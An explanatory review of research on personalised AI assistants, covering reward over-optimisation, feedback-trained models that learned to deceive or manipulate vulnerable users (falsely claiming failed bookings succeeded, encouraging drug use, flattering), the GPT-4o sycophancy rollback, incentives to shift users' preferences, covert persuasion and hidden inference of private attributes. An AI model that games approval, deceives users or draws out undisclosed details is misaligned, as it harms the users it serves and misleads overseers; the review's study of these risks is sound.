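A policy trained on more kinds of people should adapt better to new ones. In *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) built AlignX, a dataset of more than 1.3 million examples of personal preferences, each linked to a description of the person. They trained some models to use the description directly and others to first estimate the person's preferences from it.

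Accuracy rose by an average of 17.06% over existing methods on four benchmarks, and the models adapted to preferences absent from their training data. Such a model can adapt to a new user from a description in the prompt, without further training. But its performance depends on how well the descriptions in its training data match real people. Higher accuracy also does not guarantee better responses, as the experiments with reward models show.

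### Over-optimising a personal reward

Every method that relies on an estimated reward is vulnerable to errors in that estimate. Suppose Ana's weights were estimated from ten comparisons between one-paragraph and three-paragraph answers, and correctly predict that she prefers three paragraphs. With four candidates, best-of-N gives her a good long answer. With 64 candidates, one might run to ten pages and score -1 on brevity and 0.9 on formality. Its estimated reward would be 1.9, far above the 0.7 of the answer she got before, although nothing in her choices suggests that she wants ten pages.

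Even random errors make the chosen response look better than it is. Suppose true rewards vary between responses with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in the estimates are just as large. If the response with the highest estimated reward is chosen from four, its estimated reward averages about 1.5 and its true reward about 0.7. With 64 responses, these averages are 3.3 and 1.7. Choosing from more responses still raises the true reward, but the overestimate grows from 0.7 to 1.7. The true reward can start to fall if errors are larger for unusual responses, like the ten-page answer.

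*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023) found this pattern with general rewards. As optimisation moved a policy further from its starting model, the true reward first rose and then fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons. In a simplified model, they proved that:

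gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

M is the number of comparisons, p is the chance that a given response is relevant to the new prompt, and σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards. K is the KL divergence between the new policy and the original one. For best-of-N, the usual estimate of K is ln N - (N - 1)/N.

With ten comparisons and p = 0.1, the limit levels off at 1.5σ when K reaches 1.1, which corresponds to picking about the best of seven responses. With a thousand comparisons, it would level off at only 3.3σ. These figures are a rough guide for personal rewards, because the proof assumes that comparisons provide no information about responses outside them. A personalised reward model may do better because it can use what it learned from other people to score new responses.

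Aouad and colleagues also tested the predicted relationship, using a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons and found the best amount of optimisation for each. The highest true reward grew roughly in line with the square root of ln M. But their smallest dataset had 60 times as many comparisons as Ana's ten.

No published experiment seems to fit a reward to about ten of a real person's choices, optimise it with increasing strength, and ask that person to judge the results. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) comes closer than most, because it trains policies on individual users' rewards and measures how well they satisfy each user's true goal. Training each user's policy separately served some users poorly. Starting from policies trained for other users' preferences improved satisfaction, mainly for the users who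 had been poorly served. The separate policies may have failed because the desired behaviour was hard to discover rather than because the rewards were wrong, so the experiment does not cleanly measure over-optimisation.

Developers can reduce the risk by limiting N, by penalising distance from the starting model, or by subtracting the uncertainty from each estimated reward. If the uncertainty is 0.1 for Ana's usual long answer and 1.5 for the ten-page one, their scores become 0.6 and 0.4, and she gets the usual answer. However, subtracting the uncertainty also lowers the score of any response unlike those she has compared, including one she would have loved.

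## When the agent exploits or changes a user's preferences

The ten-page answer that exploits an error in Ana's estimated reward will probably annoy her, and her reaction can help to correct the estimate. Other failures do not produce this feedback, because the user keeps approving of what the agent does. An agent can win approval with answers that harm the user, or it can change the user's preferences until the user is easier to please. A reward model that predicts approval more accurately would not help, because the user does approve.

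### Winning approval without helping

A thumbs-up shows only that an answer pleased someone when they rated it, so flattery or false reassurance can earn one. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users in four settings to test whether reinforcement learning would produce such tactics.

| Setting | Simulated user | What the model learned to do |
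|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and likes encouragement | Encourage it |
| Booking | Asks for a ticket, but cannot see that the booking tool has failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals their views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

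The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and behaved well in almost all conversations with the simulated users. In each round, it talked to these users, and another language model predicted how satisfied they would be. The researchers then trained Llama towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

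At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially in therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with mostly sensible users, who preferred good advice. They called the rest "gameable" because harmful answers could win their approval. The model's background notes on these users implied that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also did this when the notes did not mention gullibility.

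A policy can earn more reward by singling out even such a small group. Suppose encouragement scores 1 with a gameable user and -1 with anyone else, while honest advice scores the reverse. A policy that can't tell the groups apart does best by giving everyone honest advice, for an average of 0.98 - 0.02 = 0.96. A policy that can tell them apart can score 1. Personalisation therefore removes the protection that the 2% get from the majority's preferences when everyone is treated alike.

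### Attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues first tried adding standard safety examples to each round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data.

They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a plain instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using the flagged conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage people from travelling instead, which is harder to detect. In therapy and politics, the filter caught much of the harmful behaviour, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline conversations that the filter let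 through.

Scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often did not change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were gameable, the therapy model's scores were the same as before training. Adding safety examples improved the scores without making the therapy model much safer, so a developer who relied on these tests could have concluded the problem was solved.

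*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated three of the settings with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the simulated users were gameable. Larger models exploited these users less in the therapy setting (the correlation between size and exploitation was -0.84) but more in the advice and political settings (0.81 and 0.72).

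To find out why, the researchers made the advice setting more like the therapy one. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to eliminate the link between model size and exploitation. The link became clearly negative, with larger models exploiting users less, only when the researchers also described the user's vulnerability openly and removed differences in writing style between the two kinds of user. Larger models seem to respond more cautiously to an open warning, but they are also better at detecting when someone wants validation. In one example, a trained model encouraged an aspiring fashion model to smoke to stay thin, but gave a cautious new parent healthier ways to handle stress.

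The training method may matter too. Williams and colleagues collected 160 conversations per round and trained on the ten best and ten worst, so one unusual harmful answer could have a large influence. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five answers to the same message, so a model could learn a harmful answer only if it already produced such answers fairly often, and safety training makes them rare. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training exploited gameable therapy users about as much as the smallest chatbots did, while 7-billion-parameter chatbots showed little or no exploitation. One 4-billion-parameter chatbot showed no exploitation during the first half of training but later exploited users more than two smaller chatbots did.

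Neither experiment involved real users. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real people would reward harmful answers, which seems plausible. The results do not show how large that minority is, or how easily a chatbot could identify its members from ordinary conversation.

### The GPT-4o update

In the best-known case with real users, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

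The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and so probably amplified the problem. It also found cases where the chatbot's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but no evidence that memory does so in general. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish a comparison isolating the effect of the ratings.

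Before the release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour seemed slightly wrong. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and its other tests looked good. It released the update because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. A trial that measures whether people like a model cannot easily detect sycophancy, because people may like sycophantic answers.

User trials can catch other errors. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a chatbot for social conversation. A reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high rate. But active users engaged with the chatbot 2.9% less, and its developers concluded that they had over-optimised the reward. Measuring engagement exposed this mistake because people did not like the result, but it would not expose flattery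 that people enjoy.

The GPT-4o update went to everyone, so it does not show a system singling out vulnerable users. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when people come to regret what they first enjoyed, as the impulsive users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model do, but it helps less if the system can change what satisfies them.

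### When the reward function changes

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action can change the agent's situation but not the reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, introduced dynamic-reward Markov decision processes, in which an action can change both. At each step t, the person has a cognitive state θ_t, which covers their preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how they judge outcomes. The agent takes action a_t in situation s_t. The next situation and the next cognitive state both depend on that action:

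(s_t, θ_t, a_t) → (s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1})

Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, so an action can be good under one state's reward function and bad under another's. To define the best policy, the designer must choose which reward function to apply at each step.

Suppose a news app chooses between varied news and outrage each week. One week of outrage permanently changes how much the user values them.

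| | Value at first | Value after a week of outrage |
|---|---|---|
| Varied news | 5 | 3 |
| Outrage | 4 | 8 |

Ten weeks of varied news are worth 50. Ten weeks of outrage are worth 76, with 4 in the first week and 8 in each of the other nine. An app that maximises total satisfaction, scoring each week by the user's preferences in that week, will therefore choose outrage, although it is worth only 40 by the user's original preferences. An app that plans only one week ahead will choose varied news, which scores 5 against 4 for outrage, but one that plans two weeks ahead will choose outrage, which scores 12 against 10.

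Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two reward functions and a change that cannot be undone. If the best average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, an agent that plans far enough ahead and maximises the user's satisfaction at the time will cause the change. However, a shorter planning horizon is not always safer. Clickbait gets a click today but makes people trust a service less, and only an agent that looks further ahead will take that loss into account.

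We cannot tell from the numbers alone whether a change is bad. If we replace varied news with pop music and outrage with opera, the same table describes someone who learns to love opera, and few people would object to that. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with examples in which changing the story, but not the mathematics, can make influence seem desirable.

### Eight notions of alignment

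The paper compares eight objectives a designer might choose. The third column applies them to the news app, assuming the user's preferences would not have changed without the app.

| Objective | How it judges the ten weeks | Choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the preferences the user has each week | Outrage | Can reward changing the user |
| Final reward | By the preferences the user ends up with | Outrage | Ignores all earlier objections |
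| Initial reward | By the preferences the user started with | Varied | Holds people to views they may outgrow |
| Natural shifts | By the preferences the user would have had without the app | Varied | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | By each week's preferences, but the app must not alter how they develop | Varied | May allow the app to do almost nothing |
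| Myopic reward | By the current week only | Varied | Misses long-term benefits and harms |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Someone has to decide what is correct |
| ParetoUD | Must be at least as good as doing nothing, by every set of preferences | Depends on what doing nothing means | Often rules out everything else |

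Existing methods resemble several of these. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time are close to real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. RLHF can resemble final reward, because people judge a response after it may have influenced them. A system that estimates a user's weights once and then optimises them for months uses something like initial reward.

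Under initial reward, an agent can still have a reason to influence the user. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. An assistant serving this ambition encourages him to become one. He then hates the life, but the assistant keeps him in it because his original preferences still determine its reward.

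ParetoUD, one of the paper's own proposals, first keeps only policies that are no worse than inaction according to every reward function the person could come to have. Among these, it picks one that no other policy beats on one reward function without doing worse on another. In the news app example, whether the first step rules out outrage depends on what the user would do without the app. If they would read varied news elsewhere, outrage is ruled out, because by their original preferences it is worth 40 and varied news is worth 50. If they would read nothing, which is worth 0, outrage passes, because it is worth 40 by the original preferences and 80 by the new ones.

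Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. They think there may be no neat solution, and that designers will have to either build agents that do little or make difficult judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. Their analysis assumes that the designer already knows all the reward functions and how they change, so better methods for learning preferences would not solve this problem. They are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to treat changing preferences.

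### Removing the incentive to influence users

A designer can also try to remove the agent's incentive to influence the user. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, distinguish between removing this incentive and hiding it from the system.

A designer can stop the agent from changing users' preferences by taking away the actions that affect users, or by penalising influence heavily. In the news example, outrage earns 26 more reward than varied news over ten weeks, so a one-time penalty of 30 for changing the user's preferences is enough. Over a year, outrage earns 152 more, and the same penalty would fail. A large enough penalty would also stop a music app from introducing anyone to opera, and it would defeat the purpose of a tutor or a therapist. The designer must also estimate how the user would have changed without the system, since people's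 preferences change anyway.

The designer hides the incentive by having the system plan as if its actions did not affect certain parts of the user's state, such as their beliefs or moods. The news app would then expect ten weeks of outrage to be worth 40 and choose varied news. But its choices can still change people by accident. If a user came to prefer outrage for some other reason, the app would compare 8 with 3 and supply outrage. Ignoring its effect on the user's trust would also make clickbait look harmless.

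A system may have an incentive to influence people and still not act on it. It may have too little data or training to learn how, or too little power over people for influence to be worthwhile. For example, if outrage never became worth more than 5 to the user, the news app would gain nothing by showing it, however far ahead it planned.

### How much chatbots change people's minds

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much a chatbot can change its users' political views in an experiment with 3,160 American voters. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to a specially built chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally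 into the conversation. The other participants had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |
| 95% confidence interval for the change in support | -1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

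The covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity to mention basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities. This only partly explains its weaker effect, because even among people the covert arguments did reach, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, far below that of the open conversation. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards.

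Users of the covert chatbot were also slightly more likely to say that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. This kind of influence would therefore make it harder for an agent to keep its users, as clickbait does.

Chatbots can be very persuasive when people have a long conversation with them about an issue. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots beat champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much for charity as professional canvassers. The chatbots' advantage seemed to come from supplying a lot of information quickly, since experts who had practised with a coaching tool could match a chatbot limited to human writing speed and length.

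A detailed user model may add little to an agent's influence over its user. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on political persuasion in which tailoring arguments to the individual had a small effect compared with changing the model's size, training or instructions. But other research it cites found that messages matched to people's personalities were significantly more persuasive. In the paper's own study, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Several changes over that time, including in how close people felt to the chatbot, came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation, although personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information.

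The covert experiment is good evidence that a hidden instruction could not easily shift millions of political opinions. It is less informative about the news app, because the chatbot had to wait for someone to bring up a relevant subject, whereas a news app influences its users with every story it selects. When Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it, attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

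The chatbot also followed fixed instructions, so unlike the models in the simulated therapy setting, it could not learn from feedback which users were easiest to influence. An average shift of 1 point could mean that everyone moved a little, or that 2% of people moved by 50 points and the rest not at all. Velez and colleagues found few clear differences between the groups they compared, but a system trained on individual feedback could find a vulnerable minority that no researcher had thought to look for.

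## Inferring and acting on what users did not choose to reveal

An undisclosed attribute is something a system infers about a user that the user did not state or choose to reveal. A system may have to infer such an attribute to find the users who are easiest to influence. It can do this because some attributes tend to occur together. CAPE used such patterns to predict preferences it hadn't asked about, and a system can predict an illness in the same way.

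Suppose 1% of an assistant's users have type 1 diabetes. A user who has never mentioned diabetes asks three questions while planning a trip. (The numbers are invented.)

| Question | Share of users with diabetes who ask it | Share of other users who ask it | Chance of diabetes, given this question alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the hotel room have a fridge? | 40% | 5% | 7% |
| How much carbohydrate is in this meal? | 60% | 5% | 11% |
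| Can I take fruit juice through airport security? | 30% | 3% | 9% |

The questions are 8, 12 and 10 times as common among users with diabetes as among users without it. Together they multiply the odds that a user has diabetes by 8 × 12 × 10 = 960, from 1:99 to 960:99, which is a probability of 91%. A user who considered each question separately would see little risk in asking it.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that, among people with the same diagnosis, asking one question does not make another more likely. But people on a strict diet might ask about both carbohydrate and fridges, and a system that ignores this overlap will be too confident. If 20% of the users without diabetes who ask about carbohydrate also ask about a fridge, the fridge question only doubles the odds, and the final probability is 71%.

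Users cannot prevent such inferences by keeping their own diagnosis secret, because the system learns the pattern from other people. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, cites a method that inferred people's gender from their ratings after learning from a small number of users who had disclosed theirs. It also cites evidence that recommender systems' user vectors can reveal private attributes.

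The inference about diabetes could harm the user in several ways. It may be wrong, since about one in eleven users assigned a 91% probability of diabetes does not have it. It may be right but unwelcome, because the user wanted help with a trip, not an assistant that knows their medical history. It may also reach someone else, such as an employer. More accurate inference would reduce errors but expose more of what people wanted to keep private.

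### Inferring attributes from text

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) is the first comprehensive study of how well general-purpose language models infer personal attributes from text. In one example, someone complains online that they always get stuck at an intersection on their commute, waiting for a hook turn, and GPT-4 guesses that they live in Melbourne, where hook turns are particularly common.

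The researchers collected 520 real Reddit profiles and spent about 112 hours labelling eight attributes, including age, location and income. They could search the web and see which forum each comment came from, while GPT-4 was given only the comments. Its first guess still matched their labels 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%) and least accurate on income (62.5%). When a commercial tool removed place names and other identifying details, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to about 55%. It did not fall further because clues such as local slang remained.

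The 85% figure for GPT-4 covers only attributes that the researchers could identify themselves with reasonable certainty. They also chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. The 1,066 labels, none of which the Reddit users confirmed, cover about a quarter of the 4,160 possible combinations of profile and attribute. A much newer model seldom beat simple guessing when Neplenbroek and colleagues gave it only one conversation from each person. How much a person has written, and how much of it concerns their own life, therefore makes a large difference.

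Chatbot histories can contain a lot of such text. *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026) studied 668 ChatGPT users in the United States and the United Kingdom, who shared over 62,000 chats. The study's model predicted traits such as agreeableness and emotional stability with an accuracy of up to 60%, according to *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026). It was therefore wrong about each trait for at least two people in five, so it is unreliable for decisions about an individual.

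A chatbot can also steer a conversation towards the information it lacks. Staab and colleagues simulated one that acted as a friendly conversation partner while secretly trying to learn the user's age, sex and location. The simulated users were told not to reveal these, but the chatbot guessed them correctly 59.2% of the time. A system that can choose the most informative question about someone's travel preferences could use the same ability to draw out personal details they did not choose to reveal.

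### Wrong inferences

A model may invent details about a user when it has too little evidence. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 language models three facts about each of 150 constructed personas, then set them tasks such as writing the user's dating profile or describing the user's apartment. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, compared 143,616 of the resulting claims about the users with the three facts. Between 35% and 49% of each model's claims relied on a stereotype or had no basis. A human annotator checked 400 claims and agreed with Claude's judgement on 95% of them.

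The share of unsupported claims ranged from 27% for choosing a gift to 59% for describing the apartment. It is hard to describe an apartment the user has never mentioned without inventing something, so the rates are probably lower in ordinary use. The check counted claims as unsupported even if they happened to be true. Inventions matter more when a system stores them and later treats them as facts. In a pilot with two personas, most models kept adding inferred attributes to the user's profile, and those that added the most rarely removed any. But the prompt told them to preserve earlier attributes, so they may not usually behave this way.

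Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, gave 18 models 212 questions that contained almost no information about the person asking, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?" They asked the models to infer the person's gender, race, social class and education, and whether the person lived in a city. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 almost always guessed, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Most guesses described a white, well-off, educated city dweller, usually a man.

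If every group is equally likely to ask a question, the question gives no evidence about which group the user belongs to. A model that guesses anyway will tend to name the group it considers most common, so most of its errors will be about users from other groups. The *DAIQ* test prompted models to guess, so its results do not measure how often models make these assumptions unprompted.

An inference can also be right at first and become wrong later. *StreamProfileBench* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on posts by more than 7,000 real users of Chinese social platforms. After each batch of posts, a model updated its profile of the user and predicted the user's next interests from a list of tags. A quarter of the listed tags were correct, so random choices would find 25% of the correct ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, found 52%, and the weakest did no better than chance.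 The models tended to hold on to old interests and miss new ones. An outdated hobby in a profile is a minor nuisance, but an assistant that still thinks someone is pregnant after a miscarriage could hurt them badly.

### Accurate but unwelcome inferences

The memories that ChatGPT stores about real users are mostly accurate. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from histories donated by 80 people and found that 84% came directly from what the user had said. This is much better than the results from Sun and colleagues, probably because their tasks called for details that nobody had provided.

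Users had explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember something in only 4% of cases. Psychological information, such as a fear of failure when making major career decisions, appeared in 52% of the entries. ChatGPT had stored health information about 35% of the participants, although OpenAI's documentation said the company trained the system not to remember sensitive information unless asked. These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o classified the entries, and in a sample of 100 it agreed with human annotators about personal data 74% of the time.

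Monteiro and colleagues adapted the general user model into a tool called the Reflective Layer and used it to study how people react to inferences drawn from their own ChatGPT histories. Eighteen regular users explored the results and chose one inference in each of six categories, such as relationships and goals. The tool then added the inference it rated most sensitive from those remaining in each category. Participants rated 12 inferences each, except for one who had only 11, so the study collected 215 ratings.

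On five-point scales, participants averaged 4.33 for feeling interested, 1.67 for feeling upset and 3.97 for comfort with an inference. Even so, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. One woman said "Oh, my God, it knows" when the tool inferred that she might be socially isolated. She had not expected it to infer this from her conversations, though she did not think the inference was wrong.

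Participants were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them (an average rating of 1.74) than with intrusive inferences they expected (3.17). People may find it hard to avoid such surprises. *Beyond PII* (Wang and Feamster, 2026) surveyed 240 Americans and found that they were only a little better than chance at judging what a language model could infer from a piece of text.

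Participants in the Reflective Layer study rated 22 inferences as both inaccurate and uncomfortable, and 15 as accurate but uncomfortable. In one of the inaccurate cases, the tool had treated a detail in a pasted job advert as a fact about the applicant. The accurate ones concerned topics like gender identity and unpublished research. Some participants also objected to accurate inferences that were not especially sensitive, because they used ChatGPT for work and saw no reason for it to have information about their family.

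Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 for the chatbot's provider using it to improve conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for third-party applications that take actions for the user. Even the nine participants most concerned about privacy gave the provider an average of 3.56. Participants explained that they had chosen to deal with the provider and got something in return, which was not true of the advertisers or third-party applications.

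Eighteen people are too few to show how common these reactions are. Even if they were a random sample of ChatGPT users, 14 out of 18 would be compatible with anything from about 55% to 91% of users feeling uncomfortable with at least one inference. But the researchers recruited them through a university participant pool, social media and personal referrals, and 15 of them used language models every day. People who hated the idea of software analysing their chats would probably not have volunteered. The 215 ratings do not solve this, because they come from the same 18 people. The tool also deliberately selected sensitive inferences, so the share that caused discomfort may not apply to inferences in general.

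A small study can still reveal kinds of reaction that researchers might not have thought to ask about, such as objections to accurate but unnecessary inferences. This study's comparison between recipients is also more reliable than its averages, because each participant rated the same inferences for all three recipients. A general tendency to give high ratings would raise all three scores, so it could not explain a gap of more than a point. But the participants were imagining these uses, and might have felt differently on discovering that an advertiser already had the information.

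### How disclosure leads to more disclosure

An assistant's memory can lead users to reveal more about themselves. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated 300 users, each with 24 attributes taken from a real American census record. Each user had 80 conversations with an assistant that either could or could not read summaries of the earlier ones. The researchers kept summaries in both cases and had a language model infer the user's attributes from them. In the later conversations, the model could infer more from the summaries when the assistant had memory, and this difference generally grew over time. Memory also made the assistants' answers more helpful and more consistent with what users had said before.

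In one example, a user mentions changing shifts, and the assistant records it in its summary. In a later conversation, the assistant assumes this in its answer. The user confirms it and adds another detail, which goes into the next summary. Users revealed an attribute's value in a similar share of opening messages when the assistant had memory (21.2%) and when it did not (20.5%). After the assistant had replied, they did so in 18.5% of messages with memory and 12.1% without it.

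To test whether the assistant's own remarks caused this, the researchers edited its replies over ten further conversations. Removing every mention of an attribute cut newly inferred attributes from 96 to 58 per 1,000. Disclosures fell about twice as much as they would have if each mention affected only the user's next message. Each disclosure therefore seems to lead to further mentions, which prompt more disclosures.

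Users cannot easily stop an assistant from making these inferences. If it wrongly assumes that someone has health insurance, correcting it reveals that they do not. If they ignore the mistake, the assistant often records it and repeats it later. Declining to discuss the subject is also informative. Among simulated users trying not to state their attributes, those without insurance declined 14 percentage points more often than those with it. If 10% of users have no insurance, and 20% of them decline compared with 6% of the rest, a refusal raises the probability that someone is uninsured from 10% to 27%. In the simulation, predictions after a refusal did shift towards "uninsured", which exposed some users and mislabelled others.

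Kaneko and colleagues also ran a pilot with eight real people, who talked to the assistant with its memory alternately on and off. For all eight, the system inferred more new attributes with memory on, although the participants had instructions not to state any. If memory made no difference, the chance of this result would be about 1 in 256. The pilot is evidence that memory increases these inferences, but it is far too small to estimate by how much.

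### Information that reaches other people

An assistant that writes to other people for its user can also reveal things the user may not want them to know. Suppose it knows that the user has diabetes and, while booking a hotel for the user's work trip, asks the travel coordinator for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies. The coordinator can work out that the user has diabetes even though the assistant never mentions it, much as the assistant could from the three travel questions.

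In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They created ten synthetic users and added records of one sensitive attribute at a time, such as diabetes, a religion or financial distress. Five models acted as assistants, answering routine messages about travel, meals and meetings on the user's behalf. A separate language model read each reply and made up to three guesses about the user's private attributes. The researchers counted only tasks that the assistant could complete without the sensitive information. From the rate of correct guesses when the assistant had sensitive records, they subtracted the rate when it had none.

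The table shows the results. In the first two columns of figures, the assistant had instructions not to overshare sensitive information.

| Model | Named the attribute | Recipient could infer it | Recipient could infer it, without the privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 16.3% | 19.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 25.2% | 40.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% | 55.7% |
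| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% | 61.3% |

Searching the replies only for the names of conditions would have found almost nothing wrong with the first three models. Clues included requests for low-sodium food, a need to be back before sundown on Friday, and a question about whether the company would pay for lodging. Deleting the attribute's name from the assistant's records hardly helped. With the privacy instruction, the rate for GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at about 25%, because a list of supplies such as insulin still indicates diabetes.

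These percentages are a worst case. Each model answered every message five times, and the researchers counted a leak if any of the five replies revealed the attribute. The recipient was a language model instructed to look for private attributes, whereas a busy travel coordinator might not think about why someone wants a fridge. Some users would also accept the risk to get a suitable room. Huang and colleagues suggest that the assistant could ask whether the room has a fridge without mentioning medical supplies. In the invented example, that question raises the probability of diabetes to only 7%.

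Hiding a user model does not fully protect its contents. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* that outsiders could recover parts of the model from a personalised agent's choices, without access to the user's account or stored records.

### How remembered details affect an assistant's judgement

Details about a user can also affect answers that should not depend on them. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 language models on questions about other people's emotions. In one example, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the model must choose what he most likely feels. The correct answer is joy, whoever is asking. After nine annotators reviewed the questions, the researchers removed those whose answers might reasonably depend on a person's background, leaving 33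 questions.

The models answered with no information about the user, with an advantaged user's profile, and with a disadvantaged user's profile. The researchers constructed the profiles, which differed in things like wealth, family background and social connections. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
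|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |

Six of the 15 models were significantly more accurate for advantaged users, and one, Qwen2.5 7B, was more accurate for disadvantaged users. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 90B, adding either profile lowered accuracy by much more than the gap between the two profiles. The models' written reasoning often gave the user's circumstances too much weight, even though the question was about someone else. Zhang, Liu and August similarly found that models treated far too many user attributes as relevant.

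All of these models are now old, and newer ones may ignore irrelevant details more reliably. The profiles also stated the user's circumstances outright, but a model can be affected by its own guesses too. Panda and colleagues found that demographic guesses based on neutral questions could shape later answers. A user would then have little chance of noticing the error, because they never supplied the information and may not know the assistant is using it.

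## Limiting what is inferred, kept and used

Developers can protect users before a system infers something, while it stores the result, and when it uses or shares it. The 18 ChatGPT users in Monteiro and colleagues' study wanted controls at all three stages. Some wanted to prevent or correct certain inferences, while others did not mind accurate inferences but wanted to restrict who could use them.

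| Safeguard | What it stops | What it leaves | Cost in personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission by category | Inferences the user refuses | Clues recorded under other categories | No help that depends on the category |
| Asking the user | Wrong or hidden guesses | Whatever the answer reveals | The user's time |
| Readable profile | Errors the user notices | Anything stored in another form | Very little |
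| Expiry | Outdated attributes | The same inference made again | Lasting preferences disappear too |
| Data kept on the device | The provider reading the user's choices | Whatever the device sends | Less data to learn from |
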